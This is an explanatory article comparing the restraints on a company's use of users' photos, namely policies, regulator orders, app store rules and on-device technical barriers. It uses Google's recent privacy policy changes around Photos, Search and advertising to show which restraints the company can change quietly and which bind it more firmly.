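The restraints on a company's use of photos differ mainly in who can remove them and whether the owner would find out.

| Restraint | Who can change it | Notice of a change | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help page or press statement | The company | None promised | Leaks, tests of ads, or a regulator's inquiry |
| Privacy policy | The company | For Google, a new date and an archived copy, with more prominent notice if the change is significant | The same |
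| Regulator's order | The regulator or a court | Usually public documents | Reports or inspections that the order requires |
| App store rule | The company that runs the store | Announcements to developers | Store reviews and complaints |
| Technical barrier on the phone | The phone maker | Release notes, or a new prompt or setting | Tests by security researchers |

A written policy is the easiest of these to change. ConductAtlas lists three versions of Google's policy that took effect within five months, on 26 May, 1 October and 16 October 2026. Most of the edits were unrelated to photos, which makes an important one easier to miss. A published promise still has some legal force, because a regulator can act against a company that deceives its customers, as the FTC did over Everalbum's false assurances about face recognition.

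An order is much stronger, since the company can't rewrite it and faces penalties for breaking it. But it binds only the companies it names, and it usually comes after the harm.

App store rules apply to many more companies. Google gave developers about 15 months between announcing its photo permission policy and fully enforcing it, far more warning than photo owners apparently had of the advertising exception. The threat of removal from the store is serious for a small developer but less convincing for Google Photos, because Google runs the store.

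A technical barrier, such as limiting an app to 12 selected photos, still holds when the app maker rewrites its terms. Apple or Google could weaken that barrier in a software update, but researchers could examine the new version to see what changed. Once photos are on a company's servers, their owner mostly has to rely on the written policy and the law, unless the company processes the photos on sealed servers.

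Companies could make their promises last longer by tying each connection to the terms in force when the owner made it. Google would then have had to ask everyone who had connected Photos to Search for permission before using the results for ads, and treat silence as a refusal. This is practical, because Google had already made people who set up Personal Intelligence choose their Gemini connections again in January. But asking again in October would probably have left Google with less advertising data, since many owners would have refused or ignored the question.
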